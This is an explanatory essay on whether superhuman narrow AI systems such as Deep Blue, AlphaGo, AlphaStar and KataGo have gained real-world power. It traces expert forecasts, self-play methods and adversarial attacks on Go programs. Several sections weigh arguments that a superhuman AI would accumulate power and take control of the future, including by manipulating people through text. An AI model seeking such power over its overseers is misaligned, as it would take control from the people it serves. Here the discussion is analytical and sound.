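# Whether superhuman narrow AI has translated domain superiority into real-world power

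## What would it mean for a superhuman system to gain power?

Computers have played chess better than any human since about 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI systems have since outperformed the best people, or their makers have said so, at the board game Go, protein structure prediction, chip layout, trading, advertising, weather forecasting and simulated air combat. Yet no chess program governs anything, owns anything, employs anyone or controls what people do with it. Whether the other systems have brought more influence over the world, and to whom, is a question of fact. The answer bears on the larger argument over whether AI much cleverer than people would end up controlling them.

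### Terms

Narrow AI means a system built or trained for one kind of task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives programs like Deep Blue as a prime example because they outperform people at chess but cannot apply that ability to unrelated problems. General AI means a system that can do most kinds of cognitive task and switch between them without being rebuilt. Many people think humans became dominant because their intelligence is general. Bats read sonar better than humans do, and migratory birds are remarkable navigators, but *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) attributes human dominance to an intelligence that works on practically every kind of problem.

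Superhuman means better than the best human experts at a stated task under stated conditions, not flawless. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to make progress, and a person can easily see that the game is a draw. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, would beat that person in a normal game. But it relies on searching many moves ahead, and it scores this position as a win for White until the search reaches the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

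Power is the ability to change outcomes in the world beyond the task, including against the wishes of others. Leverage is how much of that power a given advantage inside the domain brings. The word "intelligence" is often used for both skill and power. For this reason, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), split it into capability and power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly objects that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

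Agency means pursuing a goal in the world by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps. Chess engines have no agency, so they may be poor evidence about systems that have it.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a formula for how some of these pieces fit together:

impact = I×K×C + K×C + C

Here, I is intelligence, K is usable knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions an agent can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. Each runs from 0 to 1 for a given kind of goal. Every term contains C, so an agent with no control has no impact, however intelligent it is. Impact rises with intelligence at the rate K×C, so extra intelligence adds little when knowledge or control is low. A chess engine has full control for the goal of winning a game, since it can make any legal move, but almost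 none for goals outside the game.

That solves the chess puzzle a little too easily. Luuk presents the formula as a minimal scheme and did not fit it to data. The formula also takes the amount of control as given, whereas the serious disagreement is over whether a sufficiently intelligent system could gain control that nobody had granted it.

### How far above humans a machine can be

Chess has the best-known measure of a superhuman margin. Players carry ratings on a scale that Arpad Elo devised, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between them. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula for the expected score of player A against player B:

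E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Players with equal ratings can each expect to score 50%, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9%. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts the best engines' ratings above 3600. The human record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014, according to ChessBase's *Assault on the Carlsen record?* (2025). Against an engine rated 3600, Carlsen at his peak would have been 718 points behind. Since 10^(718/400) is about 62, he could expect to score 1/63, or 1.6%, which is about three draws and ninety-seven losses in a hundred games.

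The figure is only an illustration, because engines and humans are rated in separate pools. Ratings only compare players within the same pool, as the chess server Lichess explains. Engine testers choose where to anchor their lists. Pohl (2026), who runs one, sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and writes that realistic "human" Elo numbers no longer exist for engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the top engine at 3829 for one chess variant and 4101 for another. Carlsen's expected score would drop below 0.1% if the engine's rating were 4101 instead of 3600.

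The formula does not fit perfectly among humans either. Milvang found that results from 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 departed from the official table of the chess federation FIDE, and in 2024 FIDE compressed its ratings to bring the two together. For engines against people, 1.6% probably overstates how well the human would do. In the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, says he expects even an engine trained for handicap games to win every ordinary game against any human, except for perhaps one draw in many thousands.

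Handicap games avoid the problem of separate pools because people play in them. Leela Chess Zero, the project behind the open-source engine Leela, reported in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that its bots were beating grandmasters by significant margins in rapid chess while starting without a rook. In blitz, which is faster, a human needed to be close to international master strength (one title below grandmaster) to break even against a bot without its queen. In March 2026 the project offered a prize for beating a bot that starts without its knights in three-minute games. The announcement, *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026), predicts that only someone of roughly top-grandmaster strength will win it.

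In an earlier essay, *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI is narrow AI and AGI is general AI), Ted Sanders estimated that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught engine, would play at a rating of about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2500 would reliably crush it. These results show that newer bots are far stronger than that, at least in fast games. But Sanders is still right on the broader point that a good human beats an engine that is missing enough pieces.

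### Does greater intelligence win control?

In these chess games, skill makes up for a missing resource, a rook. The wider dispute is whether skill would also make up for a lack of money, allies or legal standing.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) sets out, and then answers, the argument that superhuman AI would gradually come to control the future by accumulating power and resources, which would be more available to it than to humans because it was far more intelligent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) surveys a stronger version, in which a mind that thinks faster and better than people could probably take over a human mind through text alone, and nobody could regain control of it afterwards.

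Political philosophy offers another route to the same conclusion. Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with the other, whether or not it ever does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this to a superintelligent agent and concludes that the gap in capability creates such a capacity by itself. If so, the usual remedies, such as replacing officials or narrowing their mandates, do not address the source of the problem. The claim seems to need a qualification, because Stockfish is far better at chess than its users and this does not let it interfere with anyone. The gap would have to be in the abilities that overseers use to monitor, contest and override the system.

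Grace agrees that intelligence helps in getting power, but so do money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination, and an AI system might have little of any of these. The argument depends on an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighing disadvantages in everything else, and she knows of no reason to think it would. The available evidence seems to her to point the other way. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, and elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than average. People with an IQ of 130 earn more than people of average IQ, but only by very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year.

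Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* also cites figures from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. The same table also shows that intelligence matters somewhat, since executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 above the mean at the smallest firms to 0.6 at medium-sized ones and 0.85 at the largest.

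Grace uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too much alike for comparisons among them to tell us anything about machines. About 2,000 Elo points separate the best human players from the worst, while the distance from random play up to amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800. Human variation is therefore large compared with the range below it, so a strong effect of ability on power ought to show among people. This seems right for the range up to the best humans, but the dispute is about what lies above them. A reader's comment under her essay makes the related complaint that studies usually stop at an IQ of about 130, and the people with the most wealth and power may well be above that.

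Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy have misled our intuitions because their designers meant them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning, and he remarks that physicists are not running the world. One reader asked in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. That is a fair question, because power can depend heavily on intelligence without going to the most intelligent people.

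Grace also doubts that individual intelligence explains human success. A genius in the stone age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can have drinks sent from across the oceans. The difference comes from what people discovered and shared in between, and from how well people now coordinate. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. A machine somewhat cleverer than one person should therefore not be expected to match a whole society.

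This part of her case is weaker against AI than against a lone genius, as she partly concedes. AI systems are probably better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and a commenter on Patel's post notes that a single AI can copy itself and so is already a collective. Her argument still holds in that much of a person's power depends on society allowing them to hold property, take a job, vote and be listened to. People may choose not to allow AI systems those things.

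Even a decisive advantage in skill brings little if the task has no room for improvement. Grace calls this room headroom, meaning the gap between the best current performance and the best possible. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful child can already play it perfectly. Forks have little, because people already get most of the value a fork can give. Predicting chaotic systems may also have little, because small errors grow until extra thought no longer improves the prediction. Headroom is probably large where people use clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators, or where thinking time holds up the work.

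In a contest, a better player can always take more from a worse one, so there is plenty of room to win, but if all sides improve together, nobody ends up better off. Grace imagines superb virtual prosecutors facing superb virtual defence lawyers, with the outcomes unchanged.

Perhaps the main disagreement is over how much room the world as a whole leaves for greater intelligence to gain an advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would take control, objected to Sanders that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in complicated and poorly understood domains. He said that no superintelligence can beat a short program at tic-tac-toe, whereas modern Russia could easily conquer the Earth of the eleventh century, and he placed chess much closer to the tic-tac-toe end of that range. Another commenter answered that Russia would win because of its economy and equipment,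 and that two hundred people with only modern knowledge might not get far.

Barak and Edelman expect the opposite pattern to Yudkowsky's. They argue that the world is so unpredictable over long horizons that extra ability soon stops helping, and that AI will therefore be more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive. They illustrate this with what they call a cartoon, and neither they nor Yudkowsky have measurements to support their view.

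### Whose power?

If a superhuman system brings power, that power may go to whoever controls the system rather than to the system itself. Grace expects AI systems to do most of their work for sale, as nearly everyone in an economy does. A human worker can save wages and perhaps become influential. An AI system presumably needs no wages to do what it was trained to do, so the proceeds go to the company, state or person that controls it. A system that writes advertisements, for example, would gain influence of its own only if it could slip something into them that served its own goals.

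Power held by the system, power gained by its owner and benefit to everyone can each occur without the others. Patel gives the example of the inventor Richard Trevithick, who built the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain, which had many people like him, acquired a global empire, but this did not wholly benefit the empire's subjects. For AI, Patel thinks the most likely route to dominance is automated firms outcompeting everyone else in normal capitalist ways. In that case, a system can be powerless while its owner becomes very powerful.

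So there are four things to ask about any superhuman narrow system:

- Was it superhuman, and under what conditions? Beating grandmasters in rapid chess is a different achievement from beating them at every speed, and a victory in a simulator may not carry over to the thing simulated.
- What changed outside the domain?
- Who gained: the system, its owner, the owner's rivals or the public?
- What limited the gain? The task may have had little headroom, or rivals may have copied the method. There may also have been a bottleneck, a step that still holds up the result after another step has become fast or cheap.

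## Did experts expect chess and Go to require general intelligence?

Some of the best-known people in AI expected chess and Go to require general intelligence, at least for a time. If they had been right, a champion chess program would also have been able to hold a conversation and learn other skills, and we would need to explain why it lacked real-world power. But experts disagreed even then, and few of them had in mind the method used by the machine that beat Kasparov.

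### Predictions about chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Shannon had been more careful in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He thought that a program that played chess well would force people either to admit that machines can think or to restrict further what they mean by "thinking", and he added that chess programming was perhaps of no practical importance.

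The clearest prediction came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the passage, in which Hofstadter speculated that no chess program would be able to beat everyone. Programs that could do so might exist, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

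John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, made a weaker claim. He liked to repeat the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. As McCarthy (1989) explained in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, geneticists study fruit flies because a generation takes two weeks and thousands fit in a bottle, not because anyone wants better flies. Chess would likewise be a convenient way to study how thinking works. In the 1970s, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he predicted that master-level play would take more than better search. A program would need to recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas", solve simplified versions of a position and apply the results to the real one, and probably break a problem into parts. These abilities would be useful far beyond chess, but a program could have them without being generally intelligent.

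Other experts did not expect chess to require general intelligence. Davis, a computer scientist, recalls that Hofstadter's forecast seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he acknowledges that hindsight may be deceiving him. The philosopher John Searle told the New York Times in February 1996, just after Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue, that chess is mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He thought a machine that beats us at chess matters no more than a pocket calculator that adds better than we do. The interview appears in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Many AI researchers had also lost interest in chess by then. *The Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 1991 conference panel, complained that the field did not appreciate computer chess and partly blamed the success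 of brute force.

### How Deep Blue worked

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, describes how the machine chose its moves in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). It listed every legal move, then every reply to each, then every reply to those. Deep Blue typically looked 12 plies ahead in every line (a ply is one move by one side) and 40 or more in a few selected ones. An evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line. It counted a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, and so on, then added points for positional factors that grandmasters had helped to choose. The machine then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would always pick its best move.

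With about 38 legal moves at each turn, looking 12 plies ahead gives 38^12, or roughly 10^19 positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second, so checking them all would have taken some 1,500 years. A shortcut called alpha-beta search made the search feasible. If the machine has established that move A leads to at least an even game, and then finds that move B lets the opponent win a knight for nothing, it can drop B without looking at the opponent's other replies, because B is already worse than A. When this works well, it cuts the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root. Hsu puts the total for 12 plies at about 4 billion positions, which Deep Blue could examine in twenty seconds.

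According to Hsu, the evaluation function was probably no better than a middling amateur at judging a single position. The program's strength came from applying this mediocre judgement to an enormous number of future positions. Chess 4.x, a program from the 1970s, had already shown how much speed alone could improve play. Its developers thought it played like a typical keen tournament player, rated 1400 to 1600. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000. In later measurements, each extra ply of search added 200 to 300 rating points.

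"Brute force" is a slightly unfair description of Deep Blue's method, since Hsu also credits improvements to the evaluation and to the choice of which lines to search more deeply. Simon thought the combination was similar enough to what humans do to call it thinking. The engineers and their grandmaster advisers used a good deal of general intelligence to build Deep Blue, but none of its parts had any use outside chess. Davis points out that it could not even answer simple questions about the game, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

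### From how humans do it to what the task requires

Those who made the failed predictions reasoned roughly that, because people use their general intelligence to play chess well, playing chess well requires general intelligence. This follows only if there is no other way to play it well.

McCarthy came close to stating that missing premise in his review from the 1970s, where he wrote that problem-solving processes depend more on the problem than on the solver, so chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He was right about looking ahead but wrong that master-level play also needed abstraction, and he later came across a demonstration of why.

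In 1974 Hans Berliner, a computer chess researcher, published a position meant to show that programs needed a global strategy. A person can see that White's king should walk around the pawns and capture one from behind, and that Black's king cannot stop this because it must stay near a white pawn that threatens to become a queen. Berliner argued that a program searching five plies ahead would miss this and make a pointless king move. In 1989 McCarthy asked entrants in the world computer chess championship to try the position on their programs. All the programs solved it in three to twenty seconds, using brute force and a table of positions already examined. They had no plan in Berliner's sense, but they searched far enough ahead to reach the point where the plan succeeds.

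McCarthy thought that achieving this success had held back the science. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he compared computer chess to a genetics that had concentrated on breeding racing fruit flies: "we would have very fast fruit flies". He also estimated that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human to play at its level. He imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as the normal game because they would divide the board into regions, but programs like Deep Blue could no longer search deeply. Whether a task requires abstraction can therefore depend on how much computing is available, and in the 1970s it was hard to tell whether chess required it on any machine or only on the machines of the time.

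Even Kasparov inferred a human method from a good move. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he describes Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice in the first game of their 1996 match as "a wonderful and extremely human move" and his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. He would have played it on instinct, but Deep Blue found it through the same search and calculation that produced all its other moves.

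### The same argument about Go

Less than three months after Kasparov's defeat in May 1997, the New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) made the same argument about Go. It said a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, thought this might take a hundred years or longer. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, said that brute force was worthless for Go and that a program would have to "play smart like a person".

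There were good reasons to think Go was harder than chess for computers. A Go player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess, and the newspaper calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose a single move. Adding up the pieces also doesn't help much in judging who is ahead, because a stone's value depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture it.

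Some specialists still thought that computers would beat the best Go players without any great advance in machine understanding. In 2007 Hsu predicted a champion-level machine within ten years, using essentially Deep Blue's method on much faster hardware. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes a program that tested each candidate move by repeatedly playing random legal moves from there to the end of the game. If one move led to a win in 73% of these random games and another in 54%, the first was probably better. The simplest version needs only the rules. By 2014 programs of this type played like very strong amateurs, and Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto expected "intelligence-free artificial intelligence" to match the grandmasters eventually.

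Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sae Dol by four games to one in March 2016. It combined search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself. Fotland had been right that Deep Blue's approach would not be enough, and McCarthy that a Go program would have to pick out a few promising moves and ignore the rest. McCarthy had also thought it absolutely necessary to divide the board into separate regions. Nobody programmed AlphaGo to do that, although its networks may have learned something similar.

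AlphaGo's learned sense of a good move was more like human intuition than Deep Blue's point-counting was. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, says AlphaGo had to be creative, "not just calculative". The people who said Go required something that chess did not were correct, but that extra ability was also narrow, since AlphaGo could only play Go.

### Did people move the bar?

Hsu complains that critics turned to Go as soon as Deep Blue had won at chess. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, had anticipated this in 1996, when he asked what the new arbitrary measure would be and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without triggering an audit.

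A fair test of the charge needs someone who gave a view both before and after a machine's victory. The charge doesn't apply to Searle, who never thought chess was a good test, but it does apply to Hofstadter, who openly changed his mind. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told the Times in an interview printed by The Spokesman-Review. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but one could bypass deep thinking in chess, the way one can fly without flapping wings. He now drew the line at music and literature, which he said required a soul. Years later his attitude to Deep Blue was still "so what?", according to a profile quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*.

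It seems reasonable to drop a test after finding another way to pass it, but whether the change of mind is fair depends on the reason given. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) separates a bad reason from a good one. The bad reason is that Deep Blue only searches "blindly". He argues that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, so a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind from the inside, as presumably would a brain. He uses the same comparison as Hofstadter to make the opposite point, that denying Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The good reason is that Deep Blue was narrow, since it could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece.

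By that second standard, nobody moved the goalposts. The chess program Hofstadter imagined in 1979 could talk about poetry, which Deep Blue could not do. He changed his mind only about whether a program that played chess that well would also be able to discuss poetry. People who saw this belief fail for chess and then held it just as confidently about Go are more open to criticism.

Hofstadter has since changed his mind again. In 2023 he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that he used to think anything close to a human mind was hundreds of years away. Then AI beat Kasparov, won at Go, and went on to translate, answer difficult questions and even write poetry. He said his core beliefs were collapsing and that the speed of progress terrified him. His list of milestones began with Deep Blue, which he had once dismissed. But he was most troubled by language models, which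 have a breadth that Deep Blue lacked.

### What follows for the argument about power

People who think general intelligence brings power and people who doubt it should both expect a program that can only choose chess moves to have no power, so its lack of power gives neither side much reason to change their mind. If Hofstadter's 1979 forecast had come true, generally intelligent programs would have existed since 1997, and their failure to gain influence would have been strong evidence that intelligence is not enough to gain power.

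That makes chess less reassuring, and past predictions about what machines could not do are less reassuring still. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way", according to Scientific American (1990). Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that just before AlphaGo, experts were predicting Go would take at least ten more years, but it does not name them. Fotland, who had followed the problem for decades, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

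| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | It took 40 years |
| Kasparov, 1988 | No computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | One did ten months later |
| McCarthy, 1989 | A program may beat the world chess champion in 1992 | One did in 1997 |
| McDermott, 1996 | Many years until computers challenge the best chess players | It took one year |
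| Hut, 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more for Go | It took 19 years |
| Hsu, 2007 | Champion-level Go within 10 years, by brute force | It took 9 years, by a different method |

These are forecasts that people happened to record and remember, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are wrong in general. Some were too early and others too late. Simon's forecast was thirty years too early, and he said in 1996 that he had not understood that brute force would close the gap. Hut reasoned that a fairly intelligent person could beat every existing Go program after a few months of study. That was a fair description of the programs of 1997, but it was little evidence of how long the gap would last. Hsu correctly predicted the date, though for the wrong reason.

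Even if people gain influence through trust, charm and common sense, it doesn't follow that a machine without these could never gain any. As with the argument about chess, that conclusion requires a further reason to think there is no other way.

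## Why did superhuman AI arrive first in closed domains that can be simulated?

The methods that made machines superhuman at chess and Go rely on features of board games that most human activities lack. The rules are fixed, and it is always clear who won. A computer can simulate the game exactly and with little computation, so a program can practise as much as its owner's computing budget allows. A game ends within a few hundred moves, which makes it easier to work out which moves led to the result. Losing does no harm, so a program can start by playing badly.

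A chief executive has almost none of these advantages. A company cannot rerun last year's product launch a million times with small changes, and its managers may never agree on whether the launch succeeded.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Unlike the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sae Dol, its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It began with random moves and improved through self-play, or training on games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its two parts, a neural network and a tree search, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

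The network takes in a board position and gives out a probability for each move, along with a value that estimates the result. A value of 1 means that the player to move will certainly win, and −1 that this player will certainly lose. The search then explores where the moves might lead, running 1,600 simulations for each move of a self-play game. Every simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At each step it takes the move with the highest value of

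Q + cP√N_total / (1 + N)

Here N is the number of earlier simulations that tried the move, and N_total is the number that tried any move from the same position. Q is the average value of the positions that followed the move, P is the network's probability for it, and c is a constant. Q is higher for moves that have worked well so far. The other term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability and shrinks as N grows. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the average for every move on the path.

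Suppose there are three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations, so that √N_total is 10. (The numbers are invented.)

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.1 × 10/3 = 0.333 | 0.033 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation tries B because the search has explored B much less. If B leads to a bad position with a value of −0.55, B's average falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and its total falls to about 0.16. The simulation after that goes back to A.

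Once the simulations are finished, the program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. After 101 simulations the counts in the example are 79, 20 and 2, or 78%, 20% and 2%. The network's own probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%. Since the search has looked ahead, its percentages are usually a better guide, so training moves the network's probabilities towards them. Training also moves the network's value towards the actual result of the game. It does both by reducing a single quantity, the loss:

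(z − v)² − π·log p + k‖θ‖²

In this formula, z is the result of the game (1 or −1), v is the network's value, π is the percentages from the search and p is the network's probabilities. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, small, so that the network does not simply memorise its games. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second term is 0.68 in the example above and would fall to 0.59 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better games to train on, and so on.

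AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A person playing one game a day would need more than 13,000 years to play that many. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under the time controls used in Lee's match. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won by 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

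Human examples seem to have been a limitation by then. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also learned things in an odd order. It mastered ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners soon learn about them.

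### How general was the method?

Very little of this was specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a version that left out the parts that relied on the symmetry of the Go board and allowed for draws. With almost the same settings for every game, it overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training and Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), after less than two. In a hundred games against Stockfish it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The training times are a little misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the training games.

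The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate instance for each game, so each trained player was still narrow AI.

The algorithm also needed a problem with known rules. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge that someone would have to replace to apply the method to another game, and the first item is perfect knowledge of the rules. In both training and real games, the search needs the rules to work out the position after each imagined move and to score finished games. With search, the 40-day version was rated 5,185 on DeepMind's scale. Its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055, well below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned for itself to predict the consequences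 of moves, but it still needed a simulator to practise in.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems", such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. DeepMind later predicted protein structures with AlphaFold, but AlphaFold learned mainly from structures that biologists had determined by experiment, not from self-play.

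### Harder games and real objects

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build bases and armies. Each game has a clear winner, and a program can play huge numbers of practice games. But players cannot see most of what their opponents are doing, and they have an enormous number of possible actions at any moment. A program playing at random would almost never find a sensible strategy. DeepMind therefore started by training its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, to imitate human games. AlphaStar then trained in a league against current and past versions of itself, along with other programs trained only to exploit its weaknesses.

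In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had won all ten of its StarCraft II games against two professionals. Each of its agents had trained on up to 200 years of simulated play. The agents played only one of the game's three races, on one map, and could see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. A version that had to use the camera lost a live game to one of the same professionals. Later that year, a version with a camera view and a limit on its rate of actions played all three races and ranked above 99.8% of human players, which was remarkable but not superhuman.

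OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. A match lasts about 45 minutes and requires around 20,000 decisions from each player, so it is hard to tell from the final result whether any one decision was good. OpenAI's engineers therefore added smaller rewards during the match, for example for collecting gold. The publisher also kept updating the game, and the engineers had to adapt the network to each new version or start again. The program accumulated about 45,000 years of play in ten months. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. That match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters and banned some items. OpenAI then let the public play against the program, which won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games but lost to 29 teams.

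For robots, the simulator is no longer exact, because friction, wear and soft fingertips are hard to model, and a small error in the model can ruin a movement in reality. Practising on a real robot is slow, because even one that works around the clock collects only one year of experience per year, and robots break. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. To cope with simulator errors, the researchers kept varying the simulated physics so that the hand would learn movements that worked under many conditions. After about 13,000 simulated years, the real hand solved about 60% of easier scrambles and about 20% of the hardest ones.

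AI can also beat people at some physical tasks. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich reported that its drone had won 15 of 25 races against three human drone-racing champions. Drone racing has most of the properties that help AI in closed domains. The course was known in advance, races were short, the fastest drone won, and the crashes during training happened in a simulator, which the team had corrected using data from real flights.

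### Superhuman on average

Self-play has another weakness, even in Go. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned much as AlphaZero did, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat it. These programs followed the normal rules of Go, but during training they could run a copy of KataGo's network to see how it would respond, and KataGo did not learn from its defeats.

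Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save the stones. The second attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, the attacker still won 72%.

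Yet most amateurs can beat the attacker, even though the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, who would beat those amateurs. Elo ratings cannot describe this circle because they give each player a single number. The trick is also simple enough that skilled human players have learned it and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

An idealised form of self-play would eventually find a strategy that nobody could exploit, but in practice a program mostly learns about positions that arise when it plays itself, and these rings presumably arise very rarely. Training KataGo on examples of the attack did not remove the underlying flaw. In 2024, several of the same researchers tried three defences: training on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the old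 attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. One new attacker won 91% of its games against the version trained on the hand-built positions.

A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still lose almost every game to an opponent who has looked for a weakness. This matters for power because people who stand to lose from a system's success have a reason to look for one. They might find it harder than Wang and colleagues did if the system kept learning or its owner kept the network secret. But Go is close to the best case for robustness, because its rules are fixed and all of the program's training is against an opponent.

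### Answers that a computer can check

Since about 2024, AI companies have extended this kind of training from games to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. A language model makes many attempts at a problem. A program compares the final answers with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version of this method in January 2025. Its model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

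*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove statements in a formal language, where software can verify every step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A version of Google's general model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard a year later.

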